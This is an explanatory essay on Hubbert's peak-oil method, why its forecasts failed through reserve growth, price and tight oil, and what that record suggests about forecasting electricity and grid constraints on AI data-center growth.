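# What failed peak oil predictions teach about forecasting energy limits on AI scaling

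## Oil depletion and electricity for AI: the basic concepts

Peak oil is the point at which the world's yearly oil production reaches its highest level and begins a lasting decline. The American geologist M. King Hubbert published a forecast of peak oil in 1956. He and his followers have predicted many dates for the peak, and most of their dates for the world have passed without the decline. People now make similar forecasts about electricity. The most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on very large numbers of computer chips, which need power, and many observers expect a power shortage to slow or stop the growth of AI. The question is whether people who make or rely on those forecasts can learn anything from the record of oil predictions.

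It is not obvious that failed peak oil predictions teach anything about forecasting energy limits on AI scaling. Oil formed once, over geological time, while people generate electricity as they use it. Some of the words that both debates share, especially "limit", also have several meanings.

### Stocks and flows

A stock is an amount that exists at one moment, and a flow is an amount per unit of time. The oil in a field is a stock, measured in barrels. Production from the field is a flow, measured in barrels per day, and each barrel produced reduces the stock by one.

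Electricity on a grid is almost entirely a flow. Grid operators call on power plants to match demand at every moment, as the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) explains in *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*. Batteries can shift some supply, but only by a few hours. Instead of a stock, a country has plants, lines and transformers that can deliver only so much power at once. Using all of that capacity this afternoon doesn't reduce what is available tomorrow afternoon. A shortage of equipment therefore doesn't get worse with use, as a shortage of a stock does, but it lasts until somebody builds more.

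Oil and electricity both depend on equipment and on stocks of fuel. In its 2009 review *Global Oil Depletion*, the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC) argued that the rate of production matters more to the peak oil debate than the size of the resource. The world was then producing about a thousand barrels a second, and a huge deposit that yields its oil slowly adds little to a flow of that size. UKERC also judged that production capacity was relatively inflexible until about 2016, because the projects that would raise it were already under way. Electricity draws on stocks because much of it comes from fossil fuels, which produced about 58 percent of US utility-scale generation in 2025. The main difference is that oil forecasters looked for the constraint mainly underground, while those who forecast a power shortage for AI look mainly at equipment and the time it takes to build.

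### Reserves, resource and ultimately recoverable resource

There are at least three answers to the question of how much oil a region has. The *resource* is all the oil that geologists estimate to exist there, including oil in known fields that would cost too much to extract and oil in fields nobody has found yet. *Reserves* are the oil in known fields that companies can extract at current prices with current technology. The *ultimately recoverable resource*, or URR, is the total that will ever come out of the region, past production included. (Usage varies. *The atlas of unburnable oil for supply-side climate policies*, for instance, counts as resources only the remaining oil that present or future technology can recover.)

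Take an invented region that held 100 million barrels before anyone drilled. All figures are in millions of barrels.

| | Produced so far | Reserves | Other oil in the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, with oil at $70 a barrel | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Today, with oil at $100 a barrel | 20 | 15 | 65 |
| Ten years later | 32 | 17 | 51 |

Nobody discovers any new oil between the top two rows, but the higher price makes another 5 million barrels worth extracting, so they become reserves. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Fossil Fuel Resources* (2011) uses the same two prices to make this point about real reserves. Suppose the region produces 1.2 million barrels a year. At $70, dividing reserves by production gives a little over eight years of supply. Yet after ten years of production, the region has more reserves than it started with, because exploration and better drilling have added 14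 million barrels while producers have extracted 12 million.

If the region goes on to produce another 18 million barrels and then stops for good, its URR was 50 million. No one could have read that number off the top row, because it depended on future prices, discoveries and techniques. For this reason, *Endangering the integrity of science by misusing unvalidated models and untested assumptions*, a critique of scarcity forecasts for minerals, argues that nobody can forecast URR at all. UKERC did not go so far, but the estimates it reported for the world's conventional oil ranged from 2,000 to 4,300 billion barrels. The world had produced 1,128 billion barrels by 2007, which is more than half of the low estimate and about a quarter of the high one. Hubbert's method needed a value for URR, the hardest of the three quantities to know.

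Real reserves behave much like the invented ones. Proved reserves are those that companies can recover with reasonable certainty. According to the EIA's *U.S. proved reserves and reserves changes, 2023–24*, the United States began 2024 with 46.4 billion barrels of proved reserves and produced 4.8 billion, more than a tenth of the total, but ended the year with 46.0 billion. Extensions and discoveries added 5.1 billion barrels, sales of fields between companies added a net 3.0 billion to the count, and revisions removed 3.8 billion. Falling prices can also reduce the figure. When the US oil price fell by nearly half in 2015, proved reserves fell by 11.8 percent, according to AJOT's *U.S. oil and natural gas proved reserves declined in 2015*, which reprints an EIA report.

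Reserves are therefore more like a shop's inventory than the contents of a tank. The opposite mistake is to count all the oil in the ground as supply. Early estimates for the Bakken, a rock formation under North Dakota and its neighbors, ranged from 271 to 503 billion barrels of oil in the ground. The Congressional Research Service compared these with a later government estimate that companies could recover 3.65 billion barrels, or around one percent of that oil, with the technology of the time.

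### Power, energy and the size of a gigawatt

Power is the rate at which a device uses or produces energy, just as speed is the rate at which a car covers distance. The unit of power is the watt. A device that draws one watt for one hour uses one watt-hour of energy. The EIA's *Measuring electricity* gives the example of a 40-watt bulb, which uses 200 watt-hours in five hours. A kilowatt is a thousand watts, a megawatt is a million, and a gigawatt is a billion.

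A typical nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. The Department of Energy's *How Much Power is 1 Gigawatt?* (2024) equates that to 294 land-based wind turbines or 1.9 million solar panels. Those counts use each machine's capacity, the most it can produce, but no machine runs at capacity all year. The capacity factor is the ratio of actual to maximum output. A 1,000-megawatt plant could produce 24,000 megawatt-hours in a day, but at a capacity factor of 80 percent it produces 19,200. Turbines stand still in calm weather and panels produce nothing at night, so a gigawatt of either delivers far less energy over a year than a one-gigawatt reactor.

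A constant load of one gigawatt uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The average American home bought 10,791 kilowatt-hours in 2022, according to the EIA's *How much electricity does an American home use?* (2024), so that is enough for about 810,000 homes. It is also about 0.2 percent of all the electricity the United States used in 2025. Comparisons with homes depend on whether they use average or peak load. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) compares peak loads, and equates the 1.2 gigawatts planned for a data center in Abilene, Texas, with only 313,000 homes. Its figures imply 3.8 kilowatts per home, while the yearly average is 1.2.

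The gap between average and peak also matters for the grid as a whole. US power plants had a combined capacity of about 1,281 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and they generated roughly 40 percent of what they would have produced by running at full capacity all year. Not all of the other 60 percent is available to meet new demand, because some of it is solar capacity at night and some belongs to plants that owners keep for the hottest afternoons. A grid that can generate plenty of energy over a year can still run short of power for a few hours.

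### From the power plant to the chip

A chip computes by switching transistors on and off with small voltages, and each switch uses a little electricity and gives off a little heat. These amounts add up over many calculations. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that training a recent frontier model, the stage in which it learns patterns from data, takes around 10^26 calculations. To finish in a reasonable time, companies spread the work over hundreds of thousands of specialized chips called GPUs. Training the final version of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year.

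Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less energy each time. Answering a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. But inference continues for as long as people use the model, and AI agents that work through long tasks use substantially more energy than chatbots.

Electricity reaches the chips in several steps, and a shortage can arise at any of them.

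After a power plant generates electricity, a transformer there raises the voltage, because high-voltage lines lose less energy over long distances. Transmission lines carry the power across the region to substations, where other transformers lower the voltage for local delivery. The grid operator PJM points out in *How Transmission Works* that without this system, producers would have to make electricity close to where customers use it.

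Before a new power plant or a large new customer can join the grid, it must go through interconnection. The grid operator simulates peak demand with the applicant connected, looks for lines and equipment that would overload, and estimates the cost of upgrading them. If the applicant decides to proceed after seeing the estimate, the operator works out the physical connection and gives a second cost estimate, the two sides sign an agreement, and the utility starts building. Applicants wait in an interconnection queue, with separate queues for power plants and large users. Works in Progress reports that the median power plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. Lead time is the time from ordering a connection or a power source to using it. A company can avoid some of the wait with on-site generation, which means making electricity at the data center.

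Much of a data center's power never reaches its GPUs. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts their share at about 40 percent, so a one-gigawatt site would supply them with about 400 megawatts. Part of the rest goes to other electronics and a good deal of it to cooling. In modern centers, liquid running through metal plates draws heat from the servers and passes it to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors.

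### Three meanings of "limit"

Frontier compute is the computing capacity that companies use to train and run the most advanced AI models. A power limit is a shortage of electricity that keeps frontier compute below what chips and money would otherwise allow. Jensen Huang, CEO of the chip company Nvidia, has said that "every data center in the future will be power-limited". This could mean any of three things.

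An energy limit could mean a ceiling, a level that no amount of time or money can get past. Oil has a ceiling in this strict sense, since nobody can produce more oil than the ground contains. A grid also has a ceiling today, set by its present equipment, but that doesn't determine what it could deliver in ten years.

The limit could also be a delay. A company that wants a gigawatt in 2028 gets all of it, but not until 2031. Long waits for interconnection are evidence of this kind of limit.

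The remaining possibility is that the company gets its gigawatt on time but pays more for it. Grid operators often have to run expensive local plants because the lines from cheaper ones are full. Works in Progress puts the cost of this congestion and similar inefficiencies in the United States at $11.5 billion in 2023, up 45 percent in a year.

One kind of limit can turn into another. When xAI opened its data center in Memphis in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only eight megawatts from the grid. The company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines there, replacing a delay with a cost. A delay can also look like a ceiling when supply is checked on only one date. Suppose a company's need for power doubles every year and every connection arrives two years late. The company will always have a quarter of the power it wants, even though it eventually gets every megawatt it asked for. A forecast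 that power will "limit" AI is therefore hard to test unless the kind of limit is specified. Rising total power use would refute a forecast of a ceiling, but it is what we should expect if the limit is a delay or a higher cost.

### Price elasticity in the short and the long run

When a shortage raises the price of a good, how much the price rises and how long it stays high depend on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to the change in price. Economists measure this response with price elasticity, the percentage change in quantity for a one percent change in price. If a 10 percent rise in price leads buyers to use 1 percent less, the elasticity of demand is −0.1. If the same rise leads producers to supply 2 percent more, the elasticity of supply is 0.2.

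Supply and demand for both oil and electricity respond little to price at first. An oil company cannot open a new field in a month, and a power plant already running at full output cannot produce more at any price. Buyers are also slow to respond because they will not replace their cars and furnaces over one bad winter, and many electricity customers never see the price change. Works in Progress gives the example of a clothes dryer. The electricity for one load can cost from minus 12 cents to $20 on the wholesale market, but a household on a typical fixed rate pays 64 cents at any hour.

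Low elasticity causes large price swings. The percentage price rise needed to close a gap between supply and demand is roughly the percentage gap divided by the sum of the two elasticities, ignoring the minus sign on demand. To use illustrative numbers, closing a 2 percent gap takes a 20 percent price rise if supply and demand each have an elasticity of 0.05, but only a 2 percent rise if each has an elasticity of 0.5.

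Over years rather than months, people can change the equipment itself. Oil companies drill in places that were unprofitable before, and drivers buy different cars. On the Texas grid, a surge of solar power made electricity cheaper at midday than in the evening, and developers saw that they could profit from storing it. The grid had almost no batteries in 2020 and 8.6 gigawatts of them by October 2025.

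Rules partly determine how long "the long run" lasts for electricity supply. A high price in Texas or Pennsylvania can persuade a developer to plan a power plant within weeks, but the plant cannot sell to the grid until it clears the interconnection queue. Most US grid operators process applications in order of arrival, regardless of a project's value. Regulators also cap wholesale prices, which weakens the incentive to build. The long-run elasticity of electricity supply therefore depends on how grid operators run their queues as well as on the cost of turbines and panels.

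## How Hubbert forecast oil production and what he predicted

Hubbert based the forecast that began the peak oil debate on the record of past production and an estimate of how much oil companies could ever extract. He did not factor in price. He presented *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956) in San Antonio at a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, while he was chief consultant in general geology at Shell's research company. The National Academy of Sciences had elected him the year before for his work on fluids in the earth and on oil and gas resources, according to *M. King Hubbert* (Manga, 2023).

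Hubbert later replaced part of the 1956 method with an equation. Many accounts conflate the two versions, although they have different weaknesses.

### Drawing the 1956 curve

Hubbert began with growth rates. From 1880 to 1930, US crude oil production grew by 7.9 percent a year, doubling every 8.7 years. Growth had slowed since then, but production was still rising, and past growth is little guide to how long growth can continue. The country produced 100 million barrels in 1903. Ten doublings would have raised production to about 100 billion barrels a year, two-thirds of all the oil Hubbert thought the United States would ever produce. Rapid growth also means that most production is recent. Companies took 80 years to extract the first half of the oil the country had produced by the end of 1955, and only 16 years to extract the second half.

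He then set two conditions on future production. First, because the supply of oil is fixed for practical purposes, production must begin at zero, pass through "one or several maxima" and return to zero. Second, the area under the whole curve of yearly production, from the first barrel to the last, must equal the ultimately recoverable resource, written Q∞. This follows from calculus: if P is production per year and Q is the total produced so far, P is the rate at which Q grows, so the area under a graph of P over time equals Q. People now call a bell-shaped curve of yearly production with this property a Hubbert curve.

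Many curves meet both conditions, so Hubbert used graph paper and his own judgment to choose one. On his US graph, each grid rectangle represented 25 billion barrels. He put the ultimately recoverable resource at 150 billion barrels, so the area under the whole curve had to equal six rectangles. Companies had already produced 52.5 billion barrels, a little more than two rectangles, which left just under four for future production.

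A rough calculation shows how tightly this limited the curve. If production had stayed at its 1955 level of 2.4 billion barrels a year for ten years, a steady decline of 3.3 percent a year afterwards would have used up exactly the oil that remained. If it had stayed there for 30 years, the decline would have had to be more than 9 percent a year. Hubbert ruled out such a collapse because oil flows slowly from aging reservoirs. Production was also still growing, which would use up the oil faster than in this calculation. He concluded that the peak had to come at about 1965, and that it was "almost impossible" to draw the curve very differently.

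The geometry was sound, but the 150 billion barrels came from expert opinion. Lewis Weeks, a geologist at Standard Oil of New Jersey, had estimated 110 billion barrels for the US land area, based on the production methods of about 1948. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion because recent production suggested Weeks's estimate was too low, and added 20 billion for offshore oil. As a check, he converted another geologist's estimate for all petroleum liquids to crude oil and got 144 billion.

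He also tried a total of 200 billion barrels. The extra 50 billion, as much oil as eight fields the size of the giant East Texas field, moved the peak only to about 1970. Companies were recovering about a third of the oil underground. He expected better techniques to raise that share, but too slowly to affect the date of the peak within 10 or 15 years. He thought the main result would be a gentler decline afterwards.

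### The forecasts

Hubbert applied the same procedure to other fuels and regions. All the dates are approximate.

| | Assumed total | Forecast peak |
|---|---|---|
| US oil, lower case | 150 billion barrels | 1965 |
| US oil, higher case | 200 billion barrels | 1970 |
| Texas oil | 60 billion barrels | 1965 |
| US natural gas | 850 trillion cubic feet | 1970 |
| World oil | 1,250 billion barrels | 2000 |
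| World coal | 2,600 billion metric tons | 2150 |

Hubbert expected US gas production to peak at about 14 trillion cubic feet a year, up from 10 trillion. US oil production did peak in 1970, but at 3.5 billion barrels a year rather than the 3 billion in his higher case, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*.

Hubbert's U.S. forecast was better grounded than his world forecast. The United States had already produced about a third of its assumed total, so past production determined much of the curve. The world had used only about 7 percent of its oil and gas, so nearly all of its curve had yet to be determined. To date the world peak, Hubbert had to assume how high production would rise, and he chose two and a half times the 1956 rate. He acknowledged that a higher peak would come sooner and a lower one later. His coal figures show how much the assumed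 rate can matter. If production rose to three times its 1956 rate, coal would peak in about two centuries, but at a constant 1956 rate the supply would last about 1,250 years.

The world total was also less certain than the US one. Weeks had estimated 1,000 billion barrels, and most of Hubbert's increase came from the Middle East, where new discoveries led him to raise the estimate from 155 billion barrels to 375 billion. He called the new number "a rough order-of-magnitude figure". He left oil shale and tar sands out of the curve and counted them separately, estimating 1,000 billion barrels for US shale alone. He wrote that industrial countries would still have liquid fuel after crude oil peaked, because they could make it from these other sources.

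### The logistic equation

Hubbert drew the 1956 curves by hand, without an equation (Deming, 2023, *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*). Richard Duncan offers a simple proof in a letter in Oil & Gas Journal, *Hubbert's graphical-heuristic method (1956)*: the curves are not symmetric about their peaks, unlike the bell curve usually credited to Hubbert. Even *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* (Jones and Willms, 2018), a careful mathematical treatment, attributes the bell curve's equation to the wrong paper.

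Hubbert adopted the equation in a 1962 report, when experts no longer agreed on the total. Alfred Cavallo, a physicist and energy consultant, writes in *Hubbert's model* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005) that Hubbert reviewed 14 estimates from 1956 to 1961, which ranged from 145 to 600 billion barrels. If he could work out the total from the production record, he would not have to choose between them.

The equation is the logistic, which a Belgian demographer had devised for human populations:

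dQ/dt = rQ(1 − Q/Q∞)

P is yearly production, and r is its growth rate at the start, when almost all the oil is still in the ground. Multiplying by Q makes production rise with the amount already extracted. Jones and Willms justify this by treating past extraction as a rough measure of the size of the oil economy, including its wells, pipelines and customers. The term in brackets is the fraction of the oil that remains, so growth slows as it shrinks.

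If r is 6 percent a year and Q∞ is 2,000 billion barrels, production is 0.06 × 200 × 0.9, or 10.8 billion barrels a year, after the first 200 billion barrels. It reaches 30 billion a year at 1,000 billion barrels and is back to 10.8 billion at 1,800 billion. The right side of the equation is a parabola that equals zero when Q is 0 or Q∞, so it peaks halfway between them, at Q∞/2, where the production rate is rQ∞/4. In this model, production therefore always peaks when half the oil is gone, and it falls as fast as it rose.

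Dividing both sides by Q gives a version that anyone can use with a ruler:

P/Q = r − (r/Q∞)Q

The equation gives a straight line when each year's production divided by cumulative production is plotted against cumulative production. If the data points fall on a line, it meets the vertical axis at r, the growth rate, and the horizontal axis at Q∞, the total amount that will ever be produced. In the example, the ratio is 5.4 percent after 200 billion barrels and 3 percent after 1,000 billion, and extending the line to zero gives a total of 2,000 billion. The geologist Kenneth Deffeyes used this method for world oil and estimated a growth rate of 5.3 percent and a total of 2,000 billion barrels.

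The procedure estimates a geological quantity from production statistics alone, so the estimate depends on the points staying on the line. Accepting the line also means accepting the rest of the model, because the straight line, the bell curve and the equation above are mathematically equivalent, as Claerbout and Muir (2008) show in *Hubbert math*. They see no reason why oil production should decline at the rate it grew, and they warn that the upward slope reveals little about the downward one.

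Cavallo fitted the logistic curve to US production from 1911 to 1961, the period Hubbert had used, with a range of assumed totals. The r², a standard measure of fit that equals 1 when a curve accounts for all the variation in the data, was 0.9991 for a total of 150 billion barrels and 0.9946 for 600 billion. Hubbert therefore had almost no reason, from the production data alone, to prefer the 170 billion he settled on to a total more than three times as large. He thought the curve fit more reliable than his other methods, but support for a figure near 170 billion had to come from other evidence, such as the sharp fall in discoveries of large fields during the 1950s.

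Production also depends on factors other than geology. In the early 1960s, US wells produced 7.1 million barrels a day and could have produced 3.6 million more, but regulators in Texas and other states limited output to match demand. A curve fitted to those figures therefore partly reflects the regulators' decisions.

### A close fit with the wrong total

Jones and Willms repeated the exercise for the world in the journal *FACETS*, with much more data than Hubbert had. They added BP's yearly production figures for 1965 to 2016 to an estimate of earlier production, which gave a total of 1,423 billion barrels produced by the end of 2016.

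Two methods of fitting the model gave different estimates. The straight-line fit gave r as 7.0 percent and Q∞ as 1,740 billion barrels. The second method fitted cumulative production directly, by trying different values of Q∞ and keeping the one with the smallest squared error. It gave r as 6.17 percent and Q∞ as 1,922.5 billion barrels. Its typical error was 19.6 billion barrels, about 1.4 percent of cumulative production through 2016, and on a graph its curve almost coincides with the data.

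If the fit was right, half the oil was gone by 2001, when cumulative production reached 961 billion barrels. Production should have been falling ever since, and only about 500 billion barrels should have been left in 2016. Proven reserves that year were 1,707 billion barrels. Together with past production, they came to 3,130 billion, over 60 percent more than the fitted total. Reserve figures are uncertain, and Jones and Willms mention possible political interference in them. But for the fitted total to be correct, about seven-tenths of proven reserves would have to stay in the ground forever.

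The error is visible in the yearly production rate, even without considering reserves. With the fitted values, the equation gives production of about 24 billion barrels in 2016, nearly a third below the actual 35.2 billion. The fit still looked excellent because Jones and Willms had fitted the curve to cumulative production, which changes slowly and only partly consists of the recent years in which the model went wrong. A good fit to cumulative production is therefore weak evidence about when yearly production will start to fall.

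Jones and Willms also tried a variant in which reserves can grow as companies find oil and improve their techniques. With it, they estimated a total of 5,484 billion barrels and a peak around 2052. They call these rough estimates, and there is no reason to trust them as forecasts. The comparison is still useful because changing one assumption moved the peak by half a century with the same data.

### Why the date moves so little

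People trusted the predicted peak dates even though the total amount of recoverable oil was hard to know, because under exponential growth a large error in the total causes only a modest error in the date.

Suppose a region has produced one billion barrels of oil so far, its cumulative production doubles every ten years, and production peaks when half the oil is gone. If the region's total is 16 billion barrels, the peak comes at 8 billion, which is three doublings, or 30 years, away. If the total is 32 billion, the peak comes at 16 billion, which takes one more doubling, so twice as much oil delays the peak by only ten years.

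In the logistic model, if Q₀ is cumulative production at some starting date, the time from then until the peak is:

(1/r) × ln(Q∞/Q₀ − 1)

The resource appears inside a logarithm, so doubling it adds roughly ln 2/r years whatever its initial size, or about ten years at a growth rate of 7 percent. Cavallo's figures for the United States show a similar effect. With 350 billion barrels, more than twice Hubbert's figure, the model's peak would have come only 12 years later, in 1982. The extra oil would have been used up that quickly because production would have had to climb to about 15 million barrels a day by then.

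In *An Analysis of U.S. and World Oil Production Patterns Using Hubbert-Style Curves*, the physicist Albert Bartlett (2000) calculated how the date of the world peak depends on the assumed total of recoverable oil. He used a Gaussian, or bell curve, after finding that it fitted about as well as the logistic. For each total, he found the curve that best matched production through 1995. Totals of two, three and four trillion barrels gave peaks in 2004, 2019 and 2030. On average, each extra billion barrels delayed the peak by about 5.5 days.

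That delay is short because a billion barrels is a small share of the world's oil. At the peak rate on Bartlett's lowest curve, 26.5 billion barrels a year, the world produces that much in two weeks. Forecasters' estimates differed by hundreds of billions of barrels, and an extra trillion moved Bartlett's peak by 15 years. For the United States, where a billion barrels was a much larger share of the total, each extra billion delayed the peak by about 39 days. Hubbert's two US curves imply nearly the same delay, five years for 50 billion barrels.

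The peak date's insensitivity to the estimated total also depends on growth continuing. Doubling the world total from two to four trillion barrels delayed Bartlett's peak by 26 years, which corresponds to growth of about 2.7 percent a year. At the 7 percent growth in Hubbert's early data, the delay would have been ten years. When growth slows, errors in the total matter more, and techniques and markets have more time to change before the forecast date. Cavallo counts rapid growth in demand among the main reasons Hubbert's US forecast succeeded. US demand rose by 4.7 percent a year in the 1950s and 3.9 percent a year in the 1960s.

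Because the predicted peak date barely changes with the assumed total, the production record can't do much to correct a wrong total. Bartlett's best fit for the world was only 1.1 trillion barrels, well below most geologists' estimates. Lower totals quickly worsened the fit, but higher ones worsened it only slightly. He explained that until production has passed its peak, the method can rule out totals that are too small but can't distinguish between larger ones. With data through 2016, Jones and Willms got 1.9 trillion. The two studies used different curves and definitions of oil, so the comparison is loose, but we would expect a method with this bias to give larger totals as production continues.

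### Illinois and the breeder reactor

Hubbert's 1956 paper presented the production histories of two old oil states, Ohio and Illinois, as evidence that exhaustible resources behave as he described. Ohio's production had peaked in about 1896 and declined slowly afterwards. Illinois's had peaked twice, which should have made readers cautious about assuming a single peak.

Glacial deposits cover nearly all of Illinois, and the first oil explorers could work only from the few places where the underlying rock reached the surface. They made most of the discoveries they could make this way within about five years of 1905, and production then declined for a quarter of a century. In 1937 companies began to explore with the seismograph, which uses sound waves to map buried rock. Production reached a new peak in 1940, about four times as high as the first. A forecaster who extended the production curve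 in 1930 would have predicted a slow decline to zero.

Deming goes too far in arguing that Hubbert undermined his own theory by admitting that a curve could have several peaks, and that a forecast drawn from a single curve therefore had "little to no predictive validity". If the total is right, a second peak has to fit into the area left under the curve, and Hubbert reasoned this way about Illinois. He put its ultimately recoverable resource at about 4 billion barrels, saw that companies had produced less than half of that, and predicted a third cycle of discovery. But a new technique can enlarge the total. A forecaster in 1930 who counted only the oil that explorers could find from surface rocks would have underestimated the total, and drawing the curve more carefully would not have corrected the error.

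A whole country's production curve should be smoother because the ups and downs of thousands of fields partly cancel out, but only if they are unrelated. A technique that spreads to many regions at about the same time raises production in all of them. Ohio, the state with the regular curve, produced more oil in 2019 than at its peak in the 1890s.

Hubbert was far more hopeful about nuclear technology. Ordinary reactors run mainly on uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. A breeder reactor converts the rest into fuel and can produce more fuel than it consumes. Experiments had shown that this was possible, and Hubbert assumed that complete breeding would be "standard practice within the comparatively near future". He expected engineers to take 10 or 15 years to settle on reactor designs, after which nuclear power would grow by 10 percent a year or perhaps twice as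 fast.

This assumption mattered because breeders would make even rock with very little uranium worth mining as fuel. Hubbert calculated that one square mile of a shale layer in Tennessee held as much energy as 30 billion barrels of oil, and that such rocks in the United States probably held several hundred times the energy of all the country's fossil fuels. Breeder reactors never became standard. According to a profile reproduced on the blog *M. King Hubbert & The Technocracy technate design*, Hubbert later lost faith in nuclear power after serving on a committee on radioactive waste, and came to favor solar.

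Hubbert expected reactor designers to solve their main problems within 10 or 15 years, but he expected oil engineers to make no difference to the date of the peak in that time. His graph shows nuclear power rising as oil declines, yet the oil curve depends only on the oil in the ground. It would have looked the same if reactors had been cheap, expensive or impossible to build.

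## Why the oil forecasts failed and what their defenders answer

For nearly four decades, US oil production roughly followed Hubbert's forecast. Annual production peaked at 3.5 billion barrels in 1970 and had fallen to 1.8 billion by 2008. It then rose to 4.0 billion barrels in 2018, above the old peak, and 4.5 billion in 2019. According to Deming, the 2019 figure was more than 13 times Hubbert's most likely forecast and more than six times his upper bound. By the end of 2021, the country had produced 239 billion barrels in all, already more than the total of 200 billion in Hubbert's higher case.

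US output has kept rising since. The EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) gives 13.7 million barrels a day for 2025, or about 5 billion barrels for the year, and forecasts 13.9 million for 2026.

World production also kept rising after the predicted peaks. Hubbert had expected a peak in about 2000, and President Jimmy Carter told Americans in April 1977 that production could probably go on rising for another six or eight years. Deming puts world production at 21.7 billion barrels in 1977 and 34 billion in 2018. The 2018 figure appears to include natural gas liquids, light fuels that come up with gas, while the 1977 figure does not, so crude oil production grew, but by less than the comparison suggests.

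### The fall in 2026

World oil supply did drop sharply in 2026. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises oil-importing countries, expects supply to average 4.8 million barrels a day less in 2026 than in 2025 and then reach 108.1 million in 2027, according to 崔 (2026) in *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Those figures imply about 106 million barrels a day in 2025 and 101.5 million in 2026. They cover all oil liquids, a broader measure than crude.

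The cause was a war involving the United States, Israel and Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Gulf producers could not ship their oil, so they shut wells that could still produce. The EIA estimates these shut-ins peaked at 10.9 million barrels a day in May and fell to 4.8 million by September, as exporters used convoys and pipelines that bypass the strait. World supply from March to September averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). By October the gap had narrowed to 2.9 million.

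Depleted fields do not recover in a few months. Yet someone who looked only at yearly totals would see a record in 2025 followed by a steep fall, which is what a peak would look like at first. Many people made the same mistake after the Arab oil embargo of October 1973. The embargo came three years after US production peaked, and prices quadrupled, so they took a political shortage as confirmation that Hubbert was right about world oil production.

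### The second wave

When oil prices collapsed in the 1980s, interest in depletion faded. Interest revived in March 1998, when *Scientific American* published "The End of Cheap Oil" by Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, who had each worked in the oil industry for more than 40 years. They forecast that world production of conventional oil would begin to decline before 2010. Conventional oil has no standard definition, but it roughly means oil that flows from ordinary wells, as opposed to tar sands and very heavy oil.

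Campbell and Laherrère had much better data than Hubbert. They used a commercial database covering some 18,000 fields and took the median estimate of how much oil each field would produce. When a company revised its estimate for a field, they assigned the change to the year the field was discovered. Counted this way, discoveries had peaked in the early 1960s and declined ever since, even though official reserves kept growing. Their total came to 1,800 billion barrels: 800 billion already produced, 850 billion in known fields and 150 billion yet to be found. At the 1998 rate of almost 24 billion barrels a year, the world would reach the halfway point of 900 billion in about four years.

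In *World oil supply*, Laherrère (1999) again forecast a peak within the decade, but on the condition that the price stayed near $20 a barrel. At that price, he wrote, unconventional oil would remain marginal and the decline would start.

Estimates of when oil production would peak ranged from 2004 to 2047, according to Mohr and Evans in *Peak Oil*. Kenneth Deffeyes used Hubbert's straight-line method to calculate that the world had produced half its oil by December 16, 2005, according to Resilience's *M. King Hubbert's Lower 48 Prediction Revisited*. Some established institutions were worried too. Oil & Gas Journal's *Flaws seen in resource models behind crisis forecasts for oil supply, price* reported that the IEA then expected a peak between 2010 and 2020, while the EIA projected continued growth. *Global Oil Depletion*, the 2009 UKERC review by Sorrell, Speirs and colleagues, judged a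 peak in conventional oil likely before 2030 and saw a significant risk of one before 2020.

The predicted decline in total oil supply never began. Laherrère put supply at about 85 million barrels a day in 2006 and 2007, and by 2025 it was a quarter higher.

### Reserves that grew as companies used them

Campbell and Laherrère thought that most of the growth in official reserves was an illusion. Companies had reported cautiously at first and corrected themselves later. In the 1980s, six members of OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, added about 300 billion barrels to their reported reserves without any major discovery, when larger reserves entitled a member to export more. It was reasonable to suspect the OPEC figures, and outsiders had no field data to check them.

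The broader claim held up less well. Sorrell and colleagues found that growth in known fields had apparently added more to world reserves over the previous decade than new discoveries had, and that cautious reporting did not seem to be the main reason. Operators learned more about the rock, improved their techniques and responded to prices. Brandt (2009), in *Methods of forecasting future oil supply*, notes that Campbell raised his own estimate of the world total from 1,575 billion barrels in 1989 to 1,950 billion in 2002. The average increase of 29 billion barrels a year exceeded world production, so by Campbell's estimates the world had slightly more oil left in 2002 than in 1989.

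Hubbert knew that first reports of a field's size were persistently too low and that forecasters had to scale them up, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Hubbert's Unreliability-1*. His method still underestimated production in tests on California's San Joaquin Valley and the Permian Basin.

Peter McCabe, a geologist at the US Geological Survey (USGS), raised a deeper objection in *Energy Resources* (1998). He pointed out that US crude reserves stayed at 10 to 14 years of supply through most of the twentieth century. Estimates of the much larger resource had also kept pace with production, at about 60 to 70 years of supply for half a century, which was more damaging to Hubbert's method. If geologists count only the oil they think people might want over some coming period, their total will grow as that period moves forward, and a curve drawn to fit within that total will always peak too soon.

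At least one critic, Richard Gonzalez, wrote in 1957 that estimates of 150 to 200 billion barrels for the United States would prove conservative, and that even the government's 300 billion might look low in another 20 years. Hubbert called him one of the industry's worst offenders in misleading the public. The United States had produced 239 billion barrels by 2021 and had 46 billion in proved reserves at the end of 2024. Together these already total 285 billion, not counting production in the years between.

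### Higher prices and tight oil

Oil was cheap when Campbell and Laherrère published their article, and the price kept falling, to $10 a barrel by the end of 1998. Laherrère later recalled that people thought they were crazy. The price began to rise in 2003, passed $100 in early 2008 and reached a record that July. The condition in Laherrère's 1999 forecast no longer held, and oil that had been too expensive to produce became profitable.

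The most important addition in the United States was tight oil, often called shale oil, which sits in rock so impermeable that it hardly flows. Companies extract it by drilling sideways through the rock layer and cracking it with high-pressure fluid (hydraulic fracturing). Deming credits these techniques with ending the long decline in US production. Between 2008 and 2019, production grew by more than 8 percent a year, slightly faster than the 7.9 percent Hubbert had found for 1880 to 1930, when the industry was young and small.

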